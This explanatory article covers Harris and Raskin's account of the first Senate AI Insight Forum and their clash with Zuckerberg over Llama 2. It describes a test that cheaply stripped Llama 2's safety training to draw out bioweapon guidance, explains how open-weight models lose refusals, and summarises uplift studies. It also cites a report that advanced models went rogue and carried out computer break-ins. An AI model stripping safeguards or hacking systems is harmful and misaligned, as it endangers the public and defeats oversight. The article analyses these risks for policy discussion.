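# Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin on the first Senate AI Insight Forum: the Your Undivided Attention episode of September 2023

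## What was the first AI Insight Forum, and why were Harris and Raskin there?

The first AI Insight Forum was a closed meeting about artificial intelligence in the US Senate on 13 September 2023. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, hosted it with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They brought together the heads of America's largest technology companies, union presidents, civil-rights leaders, researchers and roughly two-thirds of the Senate to discuss what an AI law should do. Eight more forums on narrower topics had followed by 6 December.

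Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin attended as critics of the industry. They co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology and host its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. Five days after the meeting, they published an episode about it, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023).

### From social media to AI

According to Politico's *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'* (2023), a podcast interview published on the same day as Harris and Raskin's own episode, Harris held a senior post at Google before co-founding the Center. He and Raskin then spent years pressing social media companies to change their business models, and in 2023 they took the campaign to AI.

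Harris expected AI to "supercharge" the misinformation that social media already spread. He also saw the same commercial pressure behind both technologies, arguing that the incentive to release a product as fast as possible outweighs talk of ethics and responsibility.

Harris and Raskin made their case in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". According to the Center's description, which accompanies TED Tech's *The AI Dilemma*, the aim was to close the gap between what the public hears in chief executives' presentations and what people close to the risks inside AI laboratories were telling them. They took those concerns to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and presented the same message at the Aspen Ideas Festival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). The Center also ran a workshop in Silicon Valley on where leading AI researchers thought the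 technology was going. Much of the pair's authority on AI therefore came from insiders whose concerns they relayed, and audiences had to take a good deal on trust about who those insiders were and how typical their worries might be.

On 20 June 2023 Harris was among a group of technology experts who met President Joe Biden in San Francisco. He described the meeting in an NPR interview, published by KALW as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*. Others at the meeting raised discrimination, predictive policing and false matches in face recognition. Harris concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy", and gave NPR the example of a viral video in which Biden appeared to announce a military draft. He favoured making companies liable for harm caused by the large models they release, because liability would slow the market down. He also compared controlling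 AI to nuclear arms control, which he believed had kept the number of nuclear states to nine when many people might have thought the spread of the bomb inevitable.

The interviewer, Mary Louise Kelly, read Harris a line from a talk he had given that March, saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our failure to control AI. She asked whether he was in that half. Harris didn't give a number, but said that the stakes were "incredibly high" and that people should call their members of Congress.

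### Why a forum and not a hearing

The Senate ordinarily works on legislation through its committees. They call witnesses to public hearings, where members question them in turn, and may later draft a bill. Schumer announced on 21 June, the day after Biden's meeting, that he wanted something in addition to this process. Gabby Miller of Tech Policy Press, which followed the whole series, reports that he thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not suffice (Miller (2023), *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*).

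Part of Schumer's reason was ignorance, which he admitted freely. He argued that Congress has a long history with labour, health care and defence to draw on, but that with AI even the experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should be asking. "In many ways, we're starting from scratch," he said (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*). Jalonick added that Senate leaders seldom take charge of such work themselves. There was also a structural reason. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later wrote in their May 2024 policy roadmap that AI does not fall neatly under any single committee, and that the people with a stake in it too often talk only among themselves.

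According to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, the closed doors were meant to encourage franker talk and reduce the grandstanding common at televised hearings, where senators had also embarrassed themselves by how little they knew about technology. Schumer, according to Fortune (2023), defended the closed format by citing the need to hear from experts in a highly technical field. He compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that committed around $280 billion to semiconductors and research. The comparison is somewhat generous to the forums, because companies stand to gain more plainly from a law that subsidises their industry than from one that restrains it.

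The forums left the legislative work with the committees. Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) reported that Schumer had also asked committee leaders to look for bipartisan agreement, and that the four senators had arranged three briefings for their colleagues that summer, one of them classified. A week before the forum, Schumer said committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI (Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*). He wanted the forums to give those committees the knowledge to draft policy. Senator Todd Young's office likewise promised, in *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (2023), to keep the committees "in the driver's seat". The forums were meant to teach senators and find out where people agreed, not to produce the text of a bill.

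The senators did have a statement of aims, Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework of June 2023. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (chiefly democratic values) and explainability. In the speech introducing it, Schumer asked for laws that would protect elections from AI-generated misinformation, shield workers and intellectual property, prevent exploitation by algorithms and guard against bad actors while promoting American innovation, but he gave no detail on how they would do this.

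Schumer used the word "innovation" in two senses in his prepared opening for the forum (Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). "Transformative" innovation meant new cures, better education and stronger national security, and "sustainable" innovation meant the tools and laws that make AI systems accountable and secure. By the second definition, a safety rule is a kind of innovation. This makes it easier for executives and their critics to support the same slogan, but it leaves open what to do when the two kinds of innovation conflict.

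### The day and the guests

The forum met in the Kennedy Caucus Room of the Russell Senate Office Building. It ran for about six hours in two sessions. Schumer moderated for three hours in the morning, and Rounds took over the questioning after an hour's break. Kang, writing for the New York Times, called it a three-hour meeting, which matches the morning session alone. Each participant had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, according to Fortune (2023). Individual senators could not ask questions in the morning session, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts complained about this to reporters.

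Most senators attended, but accounts differ on how many. Schumer told reporters outside that "over 60" had come (Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*), Miller reports more than 65, and the Press Herald reports that Schumer said more than two-thirds, which would mean at least 67. Senators could come and go, so the number in the room at any moment was probably lower.

For the guests the usual figure is 22. Senator Martin Heinrich's office's *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum* gives it, Miller gives it, and a list that CDIA compiled from news accounts has 22 names. Twelve of them came from technology companies or had made their names there:

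- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download;
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of Tesla and X;
- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir;
- Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, former chief executives of Microsoft and Google.

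Two more, Charles Rivkin and Eric Fanning, ran the trade associations of the film and aerospace industries. Three represented organised labour: Elizabeth Shuler of the union federation AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Maya Wiley and Janet Murguía led civil-rights organisations. The remaining three studied or criticised the technology professionally: Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, and Harris.

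Schumer called this "a very balanced group", but industry held 14 of the 22 seats. He had also asked for sceptics, whom he described as either people from outside the industry, such as labour and civil-rights leaders, or people inside it with the technical experience to say what should change. A former Google employee who relayed the worries of laboratory staff fits the second description well, although this is an inference because the prepared remarks name none of the guests.

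The critics had different concerns. Raji told the Post that she had tried to shift the discussion from the danger of AI that works too well for its makers to control to systems that fail now, particularly for people who are poorly represented in the data. She gave the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, saying that a good score on the medical school entrance exam does not make it fit for medical use.

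Raskin may not have been a guest in the same sense as Harris. The Center's notes to the episode call both men "invited speakers" and refer to "their statements", but Raskin is missing from the list of 22. He does appear in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's official list of participants, which has 31 names. The nine additional people are all colleagues of someone on the shorter list: Nick Clegg came from Meta with Zuckerberg, Brad Smith from Microsoft with Nadella, and Raskin from the Center with Harris. Most likely, each organisation had one principal and some brought a second person. Raskin was certainly in the room as a listed participant, but whether he had three minutes of his own is less certain. The timetable does not settle this, because 31 short statements would have fitted into the morning almost as easily as 22.

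### Open-weight models and safety training

Harris's best-known moment at the forum was a clash with Zuckerberg over Llama 2, a language model Meta had released that summer. Their disagreement depended on two technical ideas.

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Users sent in a question and got back an answer, and the company could filter either one, watch for abuse or cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run on their own machines and alter. Press reports in 2023 usually called such models "open source", and the Press Herald describes them as freely available code without the restrictions that Google and OpenAI imposed. That description is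 slightly imprecise, because the weights matter more than the code, and a developer can build restrictions into an open-weight model before releasing it.

After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. In safety training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its replies, until it tends to refuse harmful requests. This tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, and anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove it by training the model on different examples. The developer of a closed model can control or refuse that kind of retraining, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, and can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

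### The record of a closed meeting

The forum has no public transcript. Miller wrote that little was known beyond official statements, attendees' remarks to the press, and leaks. These sources differ a good deal in what they can establish.

Prepared remarks are the most reliable source for exact wording. Schumer's opening is public, the Post obtained Zuckerberg's text, and Shuler's side gave the paper an excerpt of hers. But prepared texts show only what speakers planned to say, not how anyone replied. Elkind (2023) also obtained a message to the guests from Rounds, one of the hosts, and reported it in *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*. Rounds told them that whether and how the government should regulate AI was still being debated. He was less emphatic about the need for action than Schumer, who insisted that Congress must act.

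The hosts' official statements are reliable on dates, names and format, but less reliable on how well the forum went, because the senators were describing their own event.

The most detailed accounts come from interviews with participants, each of whom had a cause to advance. Wiley spoke on CNN, and Harris and Raskin spoke to Politico and on their own podcast. Anonymous accounts describe some of the exchanges between guests. One attendee who described the statements to Fortune asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules, but others talked so openly that it is unclear exactly what those rules forbade. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published links to participants' written statements for the later forums but not for the first, so there is no official text to compare with Harris and Raskin's account of what they said.

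## What do Harris and Raskin report and argue?

The episode runs for 26 minutes and 48 seconds. The Center for Humane Technology dates it 18 September 2023 on its site, but podcast feeds give the date as 19 September. In its notes, the Center says Harris and Raskin will discuss how they felt the meeting went, what they told the senators, and what it was like to criticise Meta's language model in front of Mark Zuckerberg. In a fuller version of the notes, sent out with the podcast feed, the Center also promises a prediction of what the meeting would achieve.

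The Center's page has no transcript, so the best first-hand evidence of the hosts' arguments is what they told reporters that week. Harris spoke to Fox Business on the sidelines of the forum for *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. Both men also gave Politico a 26-minute interview about why Washington would have to move faster to keep AI's risks in check. They probably made similar points in the episode, but the interviews don't prove it.

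One claim from the recording survives in the notes because the Center corrected it. Harris said that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, couldn't find vulnerabilities in code, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break into software. The Center wrote that it could, although GPT-4 was "exponentially better at it". The Center gave no figures, and two models are too few to show exponential growth. The mistake matters because regulators would be surprised by an ability that appeared suddenly in a new model, but would have some warning if a weak ability improved. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed by August 2026 that advanced models of theirs had gone rogue and carried out computer break-ins.

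### The show of hands

After the forum, Harris and Schumer both described a show of hands. Schumer had asked everyone in the room whether government was "needed to play a role in regulating AI", and every person raised a hand, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*. Harris gave Fox almost the same account, and pointed out that Musk, Zuckerberg and all the other chief executives had raised their hands.

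He called this "an unprecedented and important step forward". He said he was excited about a safe future, not about government regulation in itself, but he thought that future was impossible unless something restrained the race between AI companies. He was "hopeful" because the guests agreed on the need for rules. He warned that the response would have to be as unprecedented as the technology, and would not be "as simple as passing a law".

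The agreement was less sudden than his description suggests. Miller reports that the day before the forum, eight companies joined the seven that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The chief executives of three of the eight (IBM, Nvidia and Palantir) attended Schumer's forum. Still, endorsing regulation in front of most of the Senate goes somewhat further than making a voluntary commitment, which a company can abandon.

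It is hard to say how much further the agreement went, because the question didn't specify a rule, an agency or a cost. Guests could raise a hand whether they wanted the government to license every large model or just wanted a little more money for technical standards. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress "should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", which commits him to very little. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licensing that other companies favoured, according to an attendee who spoke anonymously to Fortune. The same attendee noticed broad support for "some kind of independent assessments" of AI systems. This is the closest to a concrete agreement in any account of the day, but it rests on one unnamed person's impression.

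The guests also did not settle who should regulate AI. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), Washington was divided on this at the time. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted a new independent body, while Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, thought existing agencies had the competence to do the job. Miller found the same split at the forum and adds that no company offered any new commitment. Harris told Fox that "we didn't talk about specific regulatory agencies", although Musk had surprised him by saying he was glad, 99.99% of the time, that the Federal Aviation Administration exists. These accounts are compatible if some guests stated a preference in their three minutes and nobody discussed it further.

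The guest list also partly explains the unanimity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attended the second forum, on 24 October, but not the first. A week before the second, he published a manifesto that, in Miller's description, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder, so he probably would not have raised his hand in September.

The vote was still of some use to Schumer, who opened the October meeting by reminding the new guests of it. One of them, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, told Tech Policy Press that this had moved the discussion on to what the rules should be and how they should work. He said the rest was "a question of degree", which is fair, but that includes most of what companies and their critics fight over.

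### The race to release

Harris cites competition to explain why executives would ask for regulation. He told Fox that "we can predict the future" of AI because we know what the companies are racing towards, and he called this competition the "race to release".

The argument is that when one company releases a new capability, the others have to release more too, which leaves everyone less time for testing. Harris's example was voice cloning. A year earlier, he said, nobody could take three seconds of your speech and use it to talk to your bank or your grandmother in your voice, and now people could. His example also implies that the company has only a weak reason to take the harm into account, because much of it falls on the bank and the grandmother. If all this is right, the bad outcome doesn't require reckless executives, and good intentions won't prevent it.

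In a question-and-answer episode that the Center for Humane Technology published in 2025, Harris and Raskin explained more fully what a company loses by waiting. A company launches an impressive model, attracts millions of users with it, and then shows investors the number of users to raise a great deal of money. In their account, many AI companies make no profit because they are really after technological dominance. A company that skips one round of this competition therefore risks losing the investment it needs for the next.

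To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 10 points. If they release their models at the same time, each gets 5. If one rushes while the other spends longer testing, the first gets 8 and the other gets 2. For every rushed release, each company also loses 2 points through scandals, lawsuits and lost public trust in AI generally.

| Invented payoffs | B tests for longer | B rushes |
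|---|---|---|
| **A tests for longer** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits to do more testing, A gets 6 points by rushing and 5 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 1 point by rushing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by rushing either way, and so does B, so they get 1 point each when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company loses a point by slowing down alone but gains four from a rule that makes both companies slow down. An executive can therefore vote for regulation on Wednesday and release a model the next day without being a hypocrite.

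The conclusion depends on how much of the harm comes back to the companies. Rushing wins a company 3 extra points of market whatever its rival does, so the company benefits as long as it loses less than 3 from a rushed release. If the loss were greater, both companies would test for longer without any law. The liability that Harris had recommended in June could push the loss above 3 by making companies pay for more of the damage. If outsiders bore all of the harm, the companies would get 5 each whether they both rushed or both waited, so they would have no reason of their own to want a rule, even though this is when the public would need one most.

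The table leaves out the users, who gain from having a useful tool sooner. According to Schumer, guests at the forum talked about curing cancer and feeding the hungry. Harris dismissed this kind of objection when he spoke to Fox, saying that the companies are not racing to cure cancer but "to just release these new capabilities". He may well be right about their motives, but a drug developed in a race for market share works as well as any other, and a law that delays dangerous releases could also delay good ones. The race argument shows that companies may move faster than they would like, but showing how much slower would be better for everybody else takes further evidence.

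### Companies that disagree and rivals abroad

Schumer and Harris described the competition slightly differently. Schumer said that some of the companies in the room had promised to restrain themselves, but that "rogue companies" would refuse and drag everyone down to the lowest common denominator, whereas Harris sees the respectable companies as part of the race too.

The difference affects who would support a law. Suppose A now subtracts 4 points for each rushed release, while B subtracts only 1. A will test for longer whatever B does. B will rush and, by its own estimate, get 7 points, compared with 5 under a rule that makes both wait. B has a reason to oppose the rule because A would wait even without it. In this example, both companies want a binding rule only if both would otherwise rush.

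AI companies disagree about what makes the technology safe. Axios says they have brought competing plans for superintelligence to Washington, with some arguing that safety comes from spreading powerful AI and others that it comes from containing it. It is also hard to know how much business interests influence these views. At the eighth forum, in December 2023, Schumer asked each guest for the probability that AI would end in doom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tech Policy Press that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter.

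A company may also favour regulation because it hopes to burden its competitors. The investor David Sacks made this accusation in August 2026, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an episode of the *All-In* podcast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sacks argued that it would really be a government agency that had to approve each release, and that it would protect established firms. The same suspicion had come up at the eighth forum. Guests told Miller that the room quickly rejected it, though she reports no argument that refuted it.

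A raised hand is consistent with either motive, so the details of a proposal are better evidence. If every company had to pay the same large fee for approval, the fee would hurt small companies most, and Sacks would have a point. A rule that applied only to the most powerful models would be harder to explain as a favour to the companies that build them.

Amodei and Altman's support for a regulator is also what one would expect from companies in the race Harris describes, since they have more to gain from a shared rule than from holding back on their own. According to Shortform's summary, Sacks would rather have the industry coordinate on safety through open means such as papers and conferences. But sharing research doesn't oblige any company to wait, and in the table a company that waits alone loses its customers.

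If the companies promised one another to wait, each would gain a point by breaking the promise. To a customer, two companies that agree to delay their products would also look much like a cartel. Harris told Fox that the race needed "some kind of referee", and a statute could serve as one by penalising any company that broke the rule.

But no American statute binds everyone. Suppose B is a foreign company beyond the reach of US law. A rule that applies only to A lowers A's score from 1 point to 0 and raises B's from 1 to 6, so A should oppose it. The problem is smaller if B is too far behind to take A's customers, or if the law covers every model sold in America, including B's. Neither condition helps much in a contest between governments over military or economic power.

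Harris and Raskin were aware of this objection. Alongside the forum episode, the Center for Humane Technology recommended earlier episodes, including one on the AI "race" between China and the United States. In 2026 they interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that open societies must win that race for the world to avoid the worst outcomes. In its description of the interview on *Your Undivided Attention*, the Center asks whether it is really a race or a trap.

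Raskin has given a strong reason to think the trap would be hard to escape. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he said that once AI can automate coding, it can help build better AI, so whoever gets there first could in theory gain a runaway lead and out-hack every enemy. "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI," he said. If he is right, the 8 points in the table should be far higher. The race would be more dangerous than Harris described in 2023, but signatories to an agreement would also have far more to gain by breaking it. This makes Harris's comparison with nuclear arms control less reassuring, because secretly building a few extra warheads doesn't make a country better at building them.

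### Systems that fail in ordinary use

Deborah Raji, who spoke at the same forum, considered systems that already fail in use the pressing problem. Harris assumes in his argument that the new capabilities work, and Raji's example of GPT-4 and the medical school exam is a reason to check whether they do.

Competition may explain some of these failures, since a company in a hurry tests less. But extra time before a release helps only if someone uses it to test the system on the people and tasks it will meet. The person best placed to do that often works for the buyer, such as a hospital or an employer, and isn't involved in the competition between laboratories. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the fourth forum, went further and told Tech Policy Press that some kinds of AI "don't even work" for anyone. He was sceptical of software that screens job candidates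 by analysing video of them. In his written statement, he asked lawmakers to consider minimum performance requirements for especially consequential decisions.

A law of this kind has a practical advantage over any attempt to slow the race, because it requires no forecast and no agreement with China. A regulator can hold a hospital in Ohio to a standard of accuracy regardless of what a laboratory in Beijing releases. The law would do good even if Harris were wrong about where the race is heading.

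But it would not deal with the harms that worried Harris most. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software would easily pass a minimum performance test, and the same skill makes it dangerous in the wrong hands. Okezue Bell, president of the technology non-profit Fidutam, suggested at the eighth forum that present harms such as discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into catastrophic ones, in which case work on present harms would also help with catastrophic ones. That is plausible for disinformation, but much less so for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

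The independent assessments that many guests seemed to support could serve both purposes, but assessors would have to look for different things for each. Raji asks whether a medical chatbot gives patients good answers. Harris wanted to know what a model would tell someone who meant to do harm, and he brought to the forum the results of testing Meta's Llama 2 for this.

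## Was Harris or Zuckerberg right about Llama 2?

Harris was right that it costs little to remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Zuckerberg was probably right that a would-be attacker could learn little from Llama 2 that wasn't already on the internet. But a model can also help by organising and explaining public information, and neither man had evidence of how much difference that would make. The best evidence comes from trials that researchers ran in 2025.

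### What happened in the room

The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Press Herald, said Harris told the forum that his team had removed the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Two anonymous sources told the paper that Zuckerberg countered that anyone could find the same material online.

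Business Insider published a fuller account the following week, citing two senators who attended and a third person who knew about the meeting. They said the weapon was anthrax, and that Zuckerberg had told Harris anybody looking for such a guide could find one on YouTube. Harris replied that none came up there, and that any that did wouldn't match the detail and guidance Llama 2 gave.

The two reports also differ on what Harris's team did. In Business Insider's version, engineers took the model for a "test drive" and got the answer after some prompting. It doesn't mention them removing any safety training. If prompting was enough, Meta's safety training was weak, and the company could improve it in its next model. If the team had to alter Llama 2 first, better safety training would help much less, because users could remove that too. The Post's version is more likely, because chatting with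 a model doesn't cost $800.

Politico returned to the exchange in March 2024. According to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, which summarises Politico's account, Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search and people in the room burst out laughing. An unnamed official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Neither of the 2023 reports mentions a search or laughter. Zuckerberg may have searched in front of everyone, or a remark that people can find the information online may have turned into a search as people retold the story over six months.

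One of the senators who spoke to Business Insider remembered the exchange differently, as "one of the only moments in the whole thing" that made people take notice. It was easier to stand out because, by the same senator's count, 24 of the 26 speakers had said much the same thing about protecting innovation with safeguards. Both memories could be accurate, since people can laugh at a quick reply and still worry about what prompted it. Even so, all three of Business Insider's sources said there was little in-depth discussion, and one senator recalled the meeting moving straight on to the next speaker. Apparently nobody asked whether an expert had checked Llama 2's answer, or what was in the guides that Zuckerberg had in mind.

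### The case for open release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were already worried about Meta's models, and wrote to Zuckerberg in June 2023 about Llama 2's predecessor. Meta had meant to share that model only with approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). With Llama 2, Meta chose to make the weights public.

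In his prepared remarks, Zuckerberg said that Meta were "not zealots" about openness and kept some of their work closed. He gave four reasons for releasing models such as Llama 2. He wanted American companies to set the technical standard for the world, and pointed out that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He said Meta could build in safeguards by selecting the training data, testing the model for weaknesses, training it to behave well and working with cloud companies that add filters. He argued that open-source software is safer because more people can find its flaws and share the fixes. He also thought open models would give more people and businesses access to the technology.

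The safeguards are a poor answer to Harris. Zuckerberg said the filters would cover the systems that "most people will actually use", but a person planning an attack can run the model without them. Selecting the training data is more promising, because a model can't simply repeat information it wasn't trained on, although it may be able to infer some of it.

The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Users install a fix that volunteers have written for a web browser because it protects them from attackers. But if a language model's flaw is that it will help with a weapon, the attacker is the user and has no reason to install a fix.

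Zuckerberg's points about standards and access are stronger, and a frightening answer from a chatbot doesn't refute them. Harris's better reply was about who gets to weigh the benefits against the risks. He said in a statement to the Post that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'".

Zuckerberg did accept that openness might have a limit, and Meta would reconsider it if future systems came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That is very late to stop releasing models openly, because a model could greatly help somebody make a weapon while it was still worse than people at many other things.

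Sam Altman of OpenAI took a middle position. He told reporters that open source was "totally fine" for some things, that companies might not want to release others in future, and that they would have to evaluate models as they went. This is more sensible than waiting for superintelligence, but it leaves open who would evaluate the models and how bad a result would have to be to stop a release. It also required little of OpenAI at the time, since its leading models were closed.

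### What Harris's test could show

Harris's story combines three claims that need different evidence: that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safety training, that the altered model's answer was accurate, and that the answer would have helped someone make a weapon.

Removing safety training from a model is generally cheap once you have its weights, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes a similar but broader point. Zuckerberg did not dispute the point about safety training in any of the accounts.

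It is much less clear whether the answer was accurate, because no account mentions an expert who checked it. Two people familiar with Meta told Business Insider that it was no surprise Llama 2 could produce such instructions, and one of them said any language model above a certain size would do so unless its developer prevented it. But a model that no longer refuses will produce an answer even when that answer may be wrong, and a layman would struggle to tell a wrong recipe from a right one. It is also unclear whether the instructions Zuckerberg thought were on YouTube were accurate.

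Even an accurate answer may make no practical difference. Researchers call the difference that a model makes *uplift*, which can be defined as:

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success without it)

"Without it" means with everything else the person could use, including search engines, textbooks and other AI models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has to find usable instructions, get the materials and then do the laboratory work. With a search engine, the chances of succeeding at each step in turn are 90%, 10% and 2%, which multiply to a 0.18% chance of overall success. An altered model that gives a clear and accurate answer raises the first figure to 99% and the overall chance to 0.198%. The uplift is 0.018 percentage points, or 18 extra successes in every 100,000 attempts. The answer would sound horrifying if read aloud in the Senate, but it barely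 helps with getting the materials or doing the laboratory work, where most attempts fail.

If the model could also help the attacker with the laboratory work, raising the 2% to 6%, the chance of success would be 0.594% and the uplift would be 23 times as large. We can't tell from a transcript of one alarming answer which of these cases we are in. Even a very small uplift could be unacceptable if one success might kill a great many people.

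Readers of the Business Insider story argued online about whether Llama 2's answer could have been both accurate and useful. One commenter thought it almost certainly was not both, citing testimony that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given to Congress. Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, seven weeks before the forum, alongside Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). Blumenthal chaired the hearing and Hawley also attended, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) records.

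Amodei testified that some steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI tools could fill in some of these steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably". The commenter reasoned that Anthropic's best models were far better than Llama 2, so if they couldn't give reliable instructions, Llama 2 couldn't either. The only exception would be if accurate instructions for anthrax were all over the internet and Llama 2 had learned them, in which case the model added little.

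Others disagreed. One replied that the model would be much more worrying than the internet if it saved an attacker from piecing instructions together and judging whether to trust strangers on a forum. Another added that terrorists are often not very bright or conscientious, and that repeating public information could still be dangerous if it gave them ideas. Uplift as defined above misses this danger because it compares the chances of somebody already trying and doesn't count people who try only because a model made it look easy.

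The commenter's argument is strong against the claim that Llama 2 held a secret recipe, but weaker against the more modest claim that it organized scattered information, which is the step from 90% to 99% in the example. Harris may have meant something closer to the modest claim, since his reported reply to Zuckerberg was about detail and guidance. But he offered no evidence that the guidance was any good.

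Amodei was more worried about the near future. He extrapolated from the models' progress and saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, AI would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large biological attacks.

### Trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous conversations switched off. Participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the stages of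 producing a virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). By the definition above, the uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, that difference is just noise. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows you what to do with your hands. This supports Zuckerberg only weakly at most, because it concerns ordinary laboratory technique and doesn't show that YouTube hosts guides to making anthrax.

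The trial can't rule out a meaningful effect. The organisers chose the number of participants by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

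The results look very different when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Using AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

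In one set of long virology problems, the novices with AI did no better than the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everybody received the key paper at the start and didn't have to search for it. The result is shaky, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But it fits the reply Zuckerberg's critics made online that much of a model's value may lie in finding and assembling public information, and that a person who already has the right source gains less.

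The two studies are compatible. AI helped people a great deal with knowledge and much less with laboratory work, as in the first version of the invented example. But both studies mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their study as a worst-case estimate. An attacker could also have more skill than a novice.

AI companies have treated the risk as serious without waiting for better trials. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, AI notably improved novices' ability to plan how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. Earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers, in reports on their models,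 and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological attack as a credible concern.

Keeping a model closed doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study mainly used closed models, and 89.6% of them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The models may have treated some of their questions as ordinary biology, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten people could get help with a weapon. But the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards after learning of a failure.

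### Open-weight models since Llama 2

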